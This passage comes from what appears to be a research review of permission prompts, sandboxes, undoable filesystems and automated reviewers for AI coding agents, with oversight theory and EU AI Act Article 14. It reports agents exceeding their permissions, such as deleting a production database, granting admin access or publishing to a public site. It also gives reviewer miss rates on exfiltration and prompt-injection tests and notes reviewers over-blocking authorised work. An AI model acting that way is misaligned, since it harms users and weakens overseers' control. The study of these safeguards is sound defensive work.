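Software could also infer rules from a person's earlier decisions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* presented about 200 people with scenarios in which an assistant wanted personal data, for example to book a flight. For each item, people chose to always share it, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it. The researchers then built a model that predicted each person's decisions from their earlier answers and those of people with similar preferences.

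The model got 85.1% of decisions right. When it answered only if it was confident, it was right 94.4% of the time, but it covered just 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user. The test included only "always" and "never" decisions, not requests that people wanted to consider again, which were probably harder to predict. Always sharing would have scored about 69%, while the model scored 66.9% when it had no history for the user. Even with that history, it would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the user had refused.

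A more basic objection is that past decisions may not be worth copying. People in this study often shared data that the task didn't require, and they agreed to share 78% of the unnecessary items that they mistakenly thought were necessary. A system that predicted their decisions perfectly would repeat those mistakes. In everyday use, tired people may also approve requests without reading them, which would make the system more likely to predict approval in the future.

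*Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often a coding agent checks in with its user, illustrates the risk. In its evaluation, a simulated user had a 95% approval rate, so the system inferred that the user preferred fewer check-ins and skipped the plan check for low-risk plans. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a similar system might infer that the average user wants less supervision, although *Hedwig*'s evaluation excludes prompts of that kind. *Hedwig* also keeps a check for security-sensitive files regardless of the user's history.

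People may not realise that their answer to one request also affects later ones. Asking them to confirm each inferred rule, as Yan proposes, would make this clear to them. It would add a prompt, but confirming one lasting rule is probably a better use of attention than answering twenty prompts about single actions.

### How sandboxes reduce prompts

The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits, so the harness has little need to request approval for commands that stay within them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) announced the sandbox for Claude Code's shell commands. Anthropic says the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use, but gives no sample, period or method. Its staff may also find a sandbox easier to set up than most customers do.

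Bypass mode removes nearly all prompts too, but a sandbox still limits what the agent can do. The sandbox should also make the remaining prompts more informative. Suppose an agent would normally produce 1,000 prompts, five of them for dangerous commands that need to leave the sandbox. If the sandbox removes 840 harmless prompts, the dangerous share rises from 0.5% to about 3%. Dangerous requests are still rare, but research on the prevalence effect suggests that people would miss fewer of them.

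A blocked command can also look like a technical nuisance instead of a warning. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes 11 small projects built so that a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Codex ran into a sandbox restriction and asked the user whether it could run the command outside the sandbox. The request didn't show what the command would do, so the paper says users would probably approve it, even though the sandbox had given them a chance to stop the damage.

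The main drawbacks of sandboxes are setup and upkeep, and Anthropic says that anything requiring access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Users also have to restrict both files and the network, because an agent that can read a private key and contact any website can send the key out. In the collection of 290 public reports about agents mishandling files, 41 involved a sandbox that was missing or failed. A stricter sandbox can also leave users less protected if it pushes them to turn it off, as happened when some sandboxes blocked legitimate work, such as running tests or using a graphics processor.

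An agent in a sandbox can still do harm, because it can reach the project folder and any allowed websites. Anthropic's launch announcement encouraged the mistaken belief that anything inside a sandbox is harmless, overstating the protection by describing even a successful prompt injection as "fully isolated". Anthropic has since written that many of its most surprising security failures occurred in containment. It still puts most of its engineering effort there, because a safeguard based on probability will always miss something.

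### Changes that the user can undo

Another approach is to let the agent work but keep its changes provisional. The same researchers built YoloFS, a filesystem for Linux that sits between the agent and the real files. It has three main parts:

- **Staging** keeps every change in a separate layer. The user can look through the changes and then commit them to the real files or discard them.
- **Snapshots** record the state after each command. The agent sees which files a command created, changed or deleted, and can return to an earlier state. The record of the abandoned work remains, so the user can still inspect what went wrong.
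- **Progressive permission** controls access by file path and adds rules as the agent works. A path can be open, read-only, blocked or hidden, or the system can ask the user about it.

In the earlier deletion example, YoloFS would prompt the developer for access to `old-assets` because the folder is outside the project. The prompt would show the path and the operation, which should be easier to judge than the second half of a long command. If the developer approved it anyway, the photographs would remain in the real folder until someone committed the changes.

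The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on the 11 projects with hidden damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code prevented the damage in only one project, where it asked the user before continuing. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In one case, it saw that a code-checking tool had deleted two files, judged this unusual, and restored them.

Claude Code accepted the damage in the other three projects because it seemed to fit the task. For example, a deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and deleted the original, which the agent took to be normal. These changes were still waiting for approval, so a user could have rejected them, but no real users took part. A tired user might commit everything without reading it, and YoloFS would then only have moved the careless approval to the end of the session. Still, reviewing the actual changes once should be easier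 than guessing dozens of times what a command will do.

YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user interactions per task with it and 0.9 without it, and completed almost all the tasks either way. Codex also averaged 0.4 with its ordinary sandbox, so reversibility isn't the only way to keep interruptions low. Each routine task was a single file operation, and the projects with hidden damage had at most 41 lines of code. A large project could produce a list of changes too long for anyone to read carefully.

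Users may wrongly come to believe that everything the agent does can be undone. YoloFS can restore a deleted file but can't undo the leak of a password, so it controls reading in advance instead of relying on staging. Restoring local files also doesn't recall an email or cancel a payment. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) rolls back commands that its reviewer blocks and tells the agent why, but it can't reverse effects that have already left the machine either.

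### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode allows reads and ordinary project edits without review and sends most other actions to the reviewing model. The model checks each action quickly, then reasons only about those the check flags. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason. If blocks continue, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the session if nobody is available to approve actions.

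Anthropic gives the reviewer more than twenty default rules about what to block, with some exceptions. When an agent hands work to a sub-agent, the reviewer checks the handover first. Without this check, the main agent's instructions would look like the user's request from inside the sub-agent, and everything the sub-agent did might seem authorised. A separate check scans what the agent reads for planted instructions and adds a warning if it finds any.

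Anthropic has added what it calls hard denials for some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. The reviewer should never approve these actions, even if the user asks. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A hard denial is less certain to block an action than a deny rule that matches the command, because a model still has to recognise that the action belongs to the forbidden category.

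### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic's March 2026 tests show what the slower second stage gains and loses:

| Test | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, in 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed, in 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode much less annoying, but it lets a larger share of dangerous actions through. Someone doing sensitive work might prefer the quick check alone, even if it blocked one harmless action in twelve. The 17% figure is also imprecise because it is based on only about nine misses. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

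In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the automated reviewer wrongly allowed a dangerous action, it had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might overwrite the shared history on the remote server. The reviewer correctly classifies this as destructive but treats the vague request as permission.

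Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the reviewer mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%, counting both attacks Anthropic had seen while making the changes and attacks it hadn't. Among the unseen attacks, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had missed 12% of the unseen attacks before the changes, its miss rate on them would now be about 8%, so most of the improvement carried over to new attacks. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't predict the miss rate in normal use, since the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

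Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, which has no reviewer, so the auto mode result mostly shows that the models themselves resisted these attacks. The reviewer seems to have mattered more in Codex, where 19.03% of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with full access and 5.83% with automated review. OpenAI updated its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results.

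### What happened in real use?

Anthropic compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. A model rated how much harm each session contained and how clearly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data.

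This comparison uses real work, a big advantage over Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, but it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had ten sessions with serious unrequested harm, and the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions. Harmful sessions would make up 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions, even though both modes had the same number of them. Anthropic would need to publish the number of flagged sessions and the total number of sessions in each mode to rule this out.

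People also choose a mode to suit the work. Anthropic quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode to check each action by hand when working on live systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will involve more opportunities for serious harm, however careful the users are. A fair test would randomly assign similar tasks to the two modes. It would also have to account for broad allow rules, which let many commands run in Manual mode without a prompt.

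Customer reports don't settle the question either. Gusto found that auto mode blocked something in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the reviewer is useful. False alarms alone could produce that number. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 reviewed actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. The clearest benefit Anthropic reports is convenience. It says Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

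Specific cases are more persuasive evidence that the reviewer can prevent harm. At Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another session, an agent that was asked to grant read-only access to billing information tried to grant full administrative control. Auto mode blocked both actions, but these cases can't show how many similar actions it missed.

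### When the request is ambiguous

Ji and colleagues built AmPermBench, an independent test that gives agents 128 routine jobs, such as cancelling computing tasks, restarting services and deleting old files. The requests are deliberately ambiguous about what the agent may touch. Claude Code's auto mode approved most of the actions that went too far. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, besthub.dev's summary of the study, reports that 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were file edits that never reached the reviewer. Anthropic lets such edits through because version control can usually reverse them, but this doesn't help if the file isn't under version control or the edit affects another system.

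*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent. The agents' reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. They also blocked some authorised actions, and the researchers found no reliable evidence that the reviewers could tell the two kinds apart.

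Not all of these were clearly mistakes. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files. The benchmark's answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A reviewer can't enforce an unstated limit, but it can block a destructive action when the permission is unclear, and Anthropic says auto mode should do this. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the closest match by name, which the reviewer should block.

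Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated its limits, such as deleting only files that belonged to a named user and project. The reviewers judged the same actions again:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
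| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's 67% differs from the 54% in the first test because the reviewer didn't always give the same answer. In three rounds with the same 24 out-of-scope actions, it approved 13, 10 and 16. An operating-system sandbox with fixed settings doesn't vary like this.

Using a stronger model didn't solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's reviewer with Claude Opus 5.5, the new reviewer approved only one of the 24 out-of-scope actions, but this was because it refused to answer in the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of tasks, it also blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions, compared with 23 for the original reviewer.

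Some errors remained even with clear limits. Claude Code's reviewer doesn't receive the results of the agent's earlier commands, so it may get a request to cancel job 4127 without any indication of whose job that is. In the same test given to several models, reviewers approved 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without these results and 4% with them. Anthropic withholds the results because they could contain planted instructions, and says that including them made the reviewer worse in an earlier test. There may be no setting that is best against both attackers and honest mistakes. Codex's reviewer sometimes identified an action as unauthorised by the user but approved it anyway because the possible damage seemed limited.

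Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the three agents repeated all 128 jobs with limits in the requests, none proposed an out-of-scope action. This is a good reason to write precise requests, but the limits came from the benchmark's answer key, and real users may forget a limit or get one wrong.

Auto mode may therefore lead people to think the reviewer knows what they meant, when it receives only their words and some of the agent's actions. They may also take silence as a sign that it checked everything, and they can be wrong about whether it is running. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a session starts in Manual mode if the user has selected auto mode but it isn't available. A project's own settings can't turn on auto mode either, so a team that tries to make it the default this way may wrongly believe it is on.

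Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Some customers do the same for messages to other people. An engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health, for example, configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. This advice depends on people reviewing a few important actions more carefully than the paid testers reviewed a long series of prompts. That is plausible, because the person knows what is at stake and has chosen to look, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test it.

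## When does a human approval step amount to oversight?

In advising manual review of high-stakes changes, Anthropic assumes that a person's approval adds protection. An approval dialog gives someone the final say over an action, but that person may not know what the action does or may mainly want the task finished.

### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that effective oversight requires a person to have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Each is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on what could go wrong. A bare command prompt and a plan that the agent submits before it starts meet these conditions to different degrees.

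Causal power means the person can make a relevant difference. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A command prompt usually meets this condition, because the harness won't run a command that the user refuses. But the refusal covers only that command, and the agent may reach the same result another way. Rejecting a plan stops a whole course of action before it begins, but approving one gives the user less control than it seems to, because often only the model's compliance keeps later commands within the plan.

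Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the risk is and how to avert it. In the earlier deletion example, a developer who reads the whole command has good access because they know that `old-assets` holds the only copy of the photographs. Reading `npm test` carefully helps much less because its effects depend on a script that the prompt doesn't show. A plan makes it easier to notice that the agent has misunderstood the job, but a line such as "remove unused assets" wouldn't show which folder the agent would delete. Sterz and colleagues also warn that time pressure can undermine a person's understanding. Most agent prompts have no time limit, so the pressure comes mainly from the user's wish to keep working.

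Self-control includes the ability to stay focused on the task. Sterz and colleagues count oversight as ineffective if watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, however conscientious that person is. A long run of harmless approval prompts has much the same effect. Sterz and colleagues add that when a system works reliably, it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere, and this can develop into "learned carelessness" if nothing bad happens for a while. A plan is easier to attend to because the developer reviews it once, while still thinking about the task.

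An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager whose duty to pick the best candidates can conflict with the duty to guard against unfair recommendations from an AI system. A developer answering approval prompts has a similar conflict, because refusing a command delays the feature they are trying to finish. The two aims conflict less when the developer reviews a plan, since a bad plan also wastes their time, but they will probably look harder for wasted effort than for danger.

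A reviewer could appear to meet all four conditions and still let most dangerous actions through, so an approval step must also have a measurable effect on which actions get through. In the best evidence on command prompts, Anthropic's paid testers stopped only about one dangerous command in seven. Plan reviews look better on attention and motive, but Anthropic has reported no similar test of them. The high rejection rate for plans doesn't show that users spot the dangerous steps.

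### The case against relying on approval

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies from around the world. The policies covered tools such as scores that predict whether a criminal defendant will be arrested again. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, and others required human discretion. The strictest seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defined it precisely.

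Green found little evidence that people could provide the oversight these policies required. People tended to follow bad advice from algorithms and override good advice. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system, persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more.

Green's second objection is that a requirement for human oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for example, allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score has no use if it can never change a decision. Green sees little evidence for allowing the tool with human oversight if the court would not have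 allowed it without oversight.

A manager who would never give an unsupervised agent a credential for a live database might grant one if a developer must approve each command. If the developer catches few of the dangerous commands, the approval step adds little safety, even though it was the reason for granting access.

Not all of Green's evidence applies to AI agents. Governments adopt prediction tools partly because they predict better than people, and then ask people to correct them, whereas a developer often knows something the agent doesn't, such as which files are irreplaceable. Green's findings on inattention are therefore more relevant to agents than those on poor judgement. In one exception among the government tools, child-welfare staff in a Pennsylvania county overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight somewhat, for instance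 by having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

When a supervised system fails, the person closest to it may take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology's reputation at their own expense.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, and newspapers blamed the accident on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading the operators used instead was wrong. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite problems with a clogged pipe. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but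 she objects that blaming them draws attention away from the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

If the developer in the deletion example clicks yes, a log could record that they approved `rm -rf build ../old-assets` but might not record that this was the fortieth prompt of the afternoon, or that nobody had turned on a sandbox. A developer working on a personal laptop chose most of these conditions and deserves a fair share of the blame. An employee is more like Elish's operators if the employer chose the agent's settings and credentials and set the deadline.

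Sterz and colleagues treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as the conditions for moral responsibility too, which helps tell these cases apart. By that standard, someone who had no reasonable way of knowing what a script would do isn't responsible for the harm just because they approved it, though an employer or a court may still blame them. People seem to judge themselves similarly. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

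### What approval prompts are good for

Approval prompts have advantages, although some of them don't require anyone to approve anything. For example, a record of the agent's actions is useful after an accident, but the harness can log every action without pausing for approval. Approval adds the name of the person who allowed the action, which helps an investigator but also makes it easier to blame that person for everything.

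Prompts also slow the agent down. That helps only if someone uses the time to think, and the delay gives people a reason to turn prompts off. A more convincing advantage is that prompts come before the action, so the developer can still refuse it or correct a misunderstanding.

The strongest argument for approval prompts is that they can work for a few important decisions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes pausing only before high-risk actions, showing a responsible person what led up to the request, and logging the answer. Sterz and colleagues similarly suggest that people may understand the situation better if they review only some of a system's outputs. Wang and colleagues cite RTBAS, a research system that asks for confirmation depending on risk. In controlled experiments, it prevented all the targeted attacks and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2%.

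The prevalence effect should be weaker here because a larger share of the prompts people see would be dangerous. People may still be less careful with an agent's request to change a live database than with a browser's malware warning, because the request is probably legitimate much more often than the warning is false. They should do better than with a stream of routine commands, though. But a rule or a model has to pick out the risky requests, and the person never sees the ones it misses.

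Making people answerable for their decisions might also help, but Sterz and colleagues note that people who have to file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it. An agent product could avoid this by requiring a short reason for approving a high-risk action but not for refusing it, although this would need testing.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and should match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

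The company that supplies the system, which the law calls the provider, must enable the people who oversee it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". A bare prompt for each action supports some of them much better than others:

| What overseers must be able to do | What a bare prompt provides |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | One command at a time, usually with no sign of what else limits the agent |
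| Stay aware of automation bias | Nothing, and many harmless prompts may encourage it |
| Interpret the output correctly | The exact command, but often not its effects |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A chance to refuse beforehand, but no way to undo the action |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts safely | A natural place to stop, if the product also lets the user end the task |

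The requirement on automation bias is unusual because it concerns the overseer's psychology. Green's evidence suggests that a provider would achieve little by trying to meet it with a notice warning people not to trust the agent too much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that the law mentions only this bias, when other biases, exhaustion and lack of motivation also affect oversight.

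Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that told an untrained employee to approve whatever the agent requests would have trouble meeting this duty.

Most of the coding agents discussed so far probably fall outside Article 14, which covers only high-risk systems. These include systems intended for certain uses in eight areas listed in Annex III of the law, such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Others are products, or safety components of products, that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An agent that helps a developer tidy up a website is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that a company uses to screen job applicants probably would.

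That second agent would still be high-risk if it had an approval button. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. This closes a loophole that Green found in laws restricting "solely" automated decisions, where an organisation could avoid the law by having someone rubber-stamp the result.

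None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas listed in Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I

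Systems already on the market before those dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The regulation mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technology types for the bodies that will check high-risk systems, and being on that list doesn't make an agent high-risk.

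Merely asking a person to approve each action would probably not satisfy Article 14. It gives them the power to refuse but does little to help them understand or monitor the agent. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* argues that having a person check everything the agent does would comply with the article's wording but undermine the aim. However, the wording itself seems to require more, because it says that people must be able to oversee the system "effectively".

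Selective approval is more likely to amount to oversight. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* considers a pause before high-risk actions, with the relevant context on screen, a direct implementation of Article 14. Other legal analyses are more doubtful. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises Article 14 for naively assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and stop or reverse its actions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that the law requires the form of oversight to vary from action to action, and that no existing runtime control system for agents does this. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that purely reactive oversight has structural limits, so providers may also need to design for oversight in advance.

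The answer will depend on the system and on how courts interpret "effective", which the law doesn't define. A provider would have a stronger case if it could show that trained reviewers, using its actual prompts, catch most of the harmful actions they see.

### Interaction or enforcement?

Researchers also disagree about how much agent security should depend on people. Wang and colleagues argue that agent security is fundamentally a problem of interaction between agents and humans. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves out much of what the user wants, and even a perfect model can't recover information the user never gave. They cite a study in which agents that could ask clarifying questions did up to 74% better on incomplete requests than agents that couldn't. They also warn that a reviewing model may be misled by the same planted text as the agent it guards.

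Their other main argument is that all 21 products they studied keep people involved in security decisions. This is weaker evidence, because a company may keep an approval prompt for reasons unrelated to how well it works. They also counted the products in April 2026, before automated review became the default in Claude Code.

Wang and colleagues accept much of the sceptics' criticism. They call current human participation "broken" and say frequent prompts turn users into "OK-button machines". None of the mechanisms they examined provides strong protection with little user effort. They believe better design can fix this, as it improved browser warnings, but they haven't yet tested their proposals on users.

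Michael and Roesner argue for fixed enforcement, in which code applies a policy the same way every time. They consider this more predictable and robust than having a model judge each action, and they note that people who face too many prompts often grant more access than they should. Anthropic took a similar view in deciding to put most of its security engineering into containment.

Michael and Roesner acknowledge that fixed enforcement has drawbacks too. Somebody has to specify the policy exactly, and the right policy depends on the user and the situation. Strict separation between the parts of an agent can also make it less flexible. The enforcement code itself may be incorrect, since none of the 21 research designs they reviewed came with a proof of correctness.

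Code reliably enforces a limit even when the limit is too permissive. Wang and colleagues give two examples of flawed policies. One system that used a language model to write security rules missed nearly 30% of the rules it needed. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database. They attribute the deletion to a sandbox configured to allow changes to live systems during development work.

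The two sides agree more than they appear to, because Wang and colleagues count written rules and folder limits as human participation. One of their main examples of a person expressing intent directly is a rule, checkable by ordinary code, that lets an agent read only the project folder. Both sides therefore want people to make some of the decisions and code to enforce them. They still disagree, mostly about how often to ask people once the agent is running.

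The evidence on detection supports asking for approval rarely. In the deletion example, the developer knows that the photographs are irreplaceable. That knowledge is much more useful before the agent starts, when they can keep `old-assets` out of its reach, than at the fortieth prompt. Some decisions can't be made in advance, such as whether to pay a new supplier or release a particular change to customers. A fixed rule can make the agent wait in these cases, but someone who understands the request still has to decide.

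## How can one test whether overseers understand the boundary?

Most evidence about developers' grasp of containment comes from self-reports, and people can misjudge themselves. In *Quantifying Susceptibility to Spear Phishing in a High School Environment* (2020), 57 staff and students overrated their ability to spot targeted phishing emails, whatever their technical background. A better test would compare what developers believe their setup would do with what it would actually do. It would also measure how they respond to approval prompts, since a developer may know exactly where the sandbox ends and still approve a bad command without reading it.

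### Predicting what would stop an action

In a prediction task, researchers describe a setup and a concrete action, then ask overseers whether anything would stop the action and, if so, what. They run the same action on a copy of the setup filled with worthless files and score the answers against the result.

It is worth asking overseers both what the boundary blocks and what enforces it, because a developer can know that a folder is safe without knowing which layer protects it. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 studies, refers to a classic distinction between knowing how a system behaves and knowing how it works inside.

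Wu and Wei, in *Your Secrets Are Safe* (2018), used a prediction task to study private browsing, a browser mode that doesn't keep a history of the sites visited. Each of 460 people read one of 13 explanations of the mode, 12 from the desktop and mobile versions of six browsers and one a control text. Participants then answered questions about 20 scenarios, either predicting what would happen in private and standard modes or comparing the two. According to Science News' *Private web browsing doesn't mean no one is watching*, about a quarter believed that private browsing hid their device's IP address, which it doesn't. Researchers could test the wording of an agent's mode menu in the same way.

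For a coding agent, the actions might include:

- deleting a folder outside the project while the sandbox is on
- running a script that reads a file named in a deny rule
- opening a password file listed in `.gitignore` with the agent's own file tool
- running the project's tests, which nothing should stop

A `.gitignore` file lists what the version-control program git should leave out of a repository. It doesn't restrict the agent. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, warn that a user who thinks it does may send sensitive data to an outside company.

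The test should include some actions that nothing would block, or a person who always answers "something would stop it" will get a perfect score. The answer options should also include "unsure", to distinguish developers who are unsure and can check from those who are confidently wrong and see no reason to.

Researchers can also ask people how confident they are and calculate a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where lower is better. A developer who is 90% sure that a folder is protected scores 0.01 if it is and 0.81 if it isn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

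Prediction tasks may make people look better informed than they are. Someone who has never thought about sandboxes may choose "the sandbox" because it is one of the listed answers.

### Drawing and explaining back

Open-ended tasks avoid that hint. A researcher might ask a developer to draw everything between the agent's request and the deletion of a file, and to mark each place where something could stop the deletion. Or the researcher might ask the developer to explain the setup as if to a new colleague, a method called teach-back.

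In *If HTTPS Were Secure, I Wouldn't Need 2FA* (2019), Krombholz, Busse and colleagues interviewed 18 ordinary users and 12 administrators, using drawing to study how they understood HTTPS, the protocol that protects traffic to most websites. According to a 2020 poster by Mai and Pfeffer, the study also included three drawing tasks, a pilot with six people and a later validity check with nine. In *Control and Understanding in Malicious and Benign Software*, Spero, Stojmenović and colleagues chose diagrams because spatial information can get lost in verbal reports. That is a good reason to use diagrams for containment too, since much of the confusion is about what lies inside a boundary.

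Drawing can also change what people think. *Sketch-based Access Control* (2026) cites the designer Bill Buxton's argument that sketching helps people form ideas, not just record them. A developer might first realise while drawing that the agent's file tools sit outside the sandbox. Researchers should therefore leave the drawing until the end of a study, after they have measured behaviour.

A study of the Windows Vista firewall shows how to grade such mental models. The firewall had separate settings for public and private networks, but its basic interface changed only the current network's settings and didn't make this obvious. Raja (2009), in *Revealing Hidden Context*, had 60 people use both this interface and a redesign that showed the network context, in one order or the other. Raja graded their mental models as incorrect, incomplete, partially complete or complete.

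Raja also checked whether people understood how the firewall was configured. Many were wrong after using Vista's interface, but everyone was right after using the redesign. Only people who wrongly thought the firewall was on were in danger, and Raja counted them separately from those who wrongly thought it was off.

### Scoring overtrust and undertrust

The same separation works for an agent's layers. Suppose the website developer from the earlier example uses Claude Code in Manual mode, with the sandbox and auto-allow on and strict sandbox mode preventing retries outside it. A line in CLAUDE.md says to leave everything outside `site` alone. A researcher asks how likely each layer is to stop the agent from deleting `old-assets` if the layers before it don't. The numbers here are invented:

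| Layer | Believed protection | Actual protection | Overtrust | Undertrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 95% | 80% | 15 | 0 |
| Permission rule (none matches) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Approval prompt | 90% | 0% | 90 | 0 |
| Automated reviewer (off) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Operating-system sandbox | 20% | 100% | 0 | 80 |
| Average | | | 21 | 16 |

Each score is the gap between believed and actual protection, in percentage points. One would measure the written instruction's 80% by running the task many times and counting how often the model left the folder alone. The approval prompt provides no protection because auto-allow skips it.

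If the researcher let the errors cancel out, this developer would seem only 5 points too trusting. If the researcher asked only for a prediction, the developer would get it right, because the photographs survive. But a developer who thinks the prompt protects the photographs might add `old-assets` to the sandbox's writable folders for convenience, still expecting to be asked before anything is deleted. With auto-allow on, the next mistaken delete command would run without a prompt.

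In a setup where the prompt does appear, how much it protects depends on how often this developer refuses dangerous commands, which would take a different kind of test to measure.

### Test prompts in real work

Researchers can measure developers' attention by occasionally showing a dangerous-looking command in place of the real, harmless one, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. If the developer approves, the real command runs. If the developer refuses, the software should reveal the test and show the real command, so that the refusal doesn't disrupt the work.

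The danger has to be visible in the prompt, not hidden in a script that the command runs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says that monitoring can succeed only if cues are accessible and timely.

Consent is difficult because the test shows people something false about their own computers. Researchers could ask developers to join a study of how they work with agents, say that some prompts may be altered, and explain the details afterwards. Participants in Yan's experiment read that it was about collaboration with an AI assistant, which was true and didn't draw their attention to overreach. Employees may find it hard to refuse an employer's study, so managers shouldn't see individual results.

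People who expect tests will probably look harder, at least at first. To measure this effect, researchers could tell everyone that tests may occur at some point, and also tell a randomly chosen half that this week includes some. If the informed half catches far more, its results overstate how much people normally catch.

The tests also have to be rare because of the prevalence effect, so individual scores take a long time to collect. If one in every 200 prompts is a test, a developer who answers 50 prompts a day would need 80 working days to see 20 tests.

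### Separating discrimination from readiness to refuse

Because someone who refuses everything would catch every test prompt, signal detection theory combines two rates. The hit rate is the share of dangerous commands a person refuses, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless commands they refuse. From these come two measures:

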